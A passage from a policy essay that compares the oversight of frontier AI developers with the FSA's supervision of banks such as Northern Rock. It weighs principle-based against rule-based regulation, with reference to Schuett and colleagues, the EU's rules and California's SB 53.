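A frontier developer similarly sets its own limit by choosing its capability thresholds and tests. But the FSA had to approve Northern Rock's model before the bank could use it, whereas the American state laws on AI require no such approval.

Banking regulators could also check a model's predictions against actual losses. If a bank's trading model estimates a loss that should be exceeded on one day in a hundred, the bank should have about two or three worse days in a working year. Under the Basel rules, a bank that had five or more could face a higher capital requirement. An AI regulator can't count catastrophes to check a safety threshold in this way. It could have someone else repeat a developer's tests, but that would show whether the score was right, not whether the threshold was safe. Bankers and regulators badly underestimated the risk even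 with decades of data on defaults and prices.

Frontier AI also has no agreed measure, like a bank's assets, on which to base an equivalent of the leverage ratio. Training compute is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. A closer equivalent to the ratio might be a few basic safeguards that every frontier model must have, whatever its developer's tests find.

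The FSA oversaw more than 20,000 firms and had to decide which ones to give little attention, whereas an AI regulator would oversee only about a dozen developers. But the AI regulator could face the same political pressure as the FSA if its government fears losing AI companies to another country.

### Starting with principles and adding rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept many of the arguments that drew the FSA to principles. They advise governments to start with broad requirements, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. They add that some requirements could be specific from the start, and that more should probably become specific over time.

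Unlike the FSA's treatment of large banks, their proposal assumes that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They therefore want regulators and third parties to closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and they want governments to urgently build regulatory capacity.

The plan also assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. But as with planning duties, a regulator that knows too little to write good rules may also struggle to judge what firms do. Northern Rock's supervisors didn't ask about its funding, although they could have done so without writing any rules.

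Governments have only partly followed this advice. The EU imposes a broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but California's SB 53 has no principle requiring models to be safe. The FSA could fine Citigroup for carelessness that no rule described, but California's Attorney General can't use SB 53 to punish a developer merely for setting a reckless threshold.

Regulatory capacity has grown since 2024, though more in legal powers than in staff. The European Commission can now demand access to models, but the unit that uses this power started with only 36 staff, and SB 53 created no inspectors. Models have also become capable enough to break into real companies' computer systems, so regulators have more to understand. Schuett and colleagues' condition is therefore not yet met.

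If capacity stays this low, their own reasoning supports adopting more rules sooner, since they point out that principles cost more to enforce.
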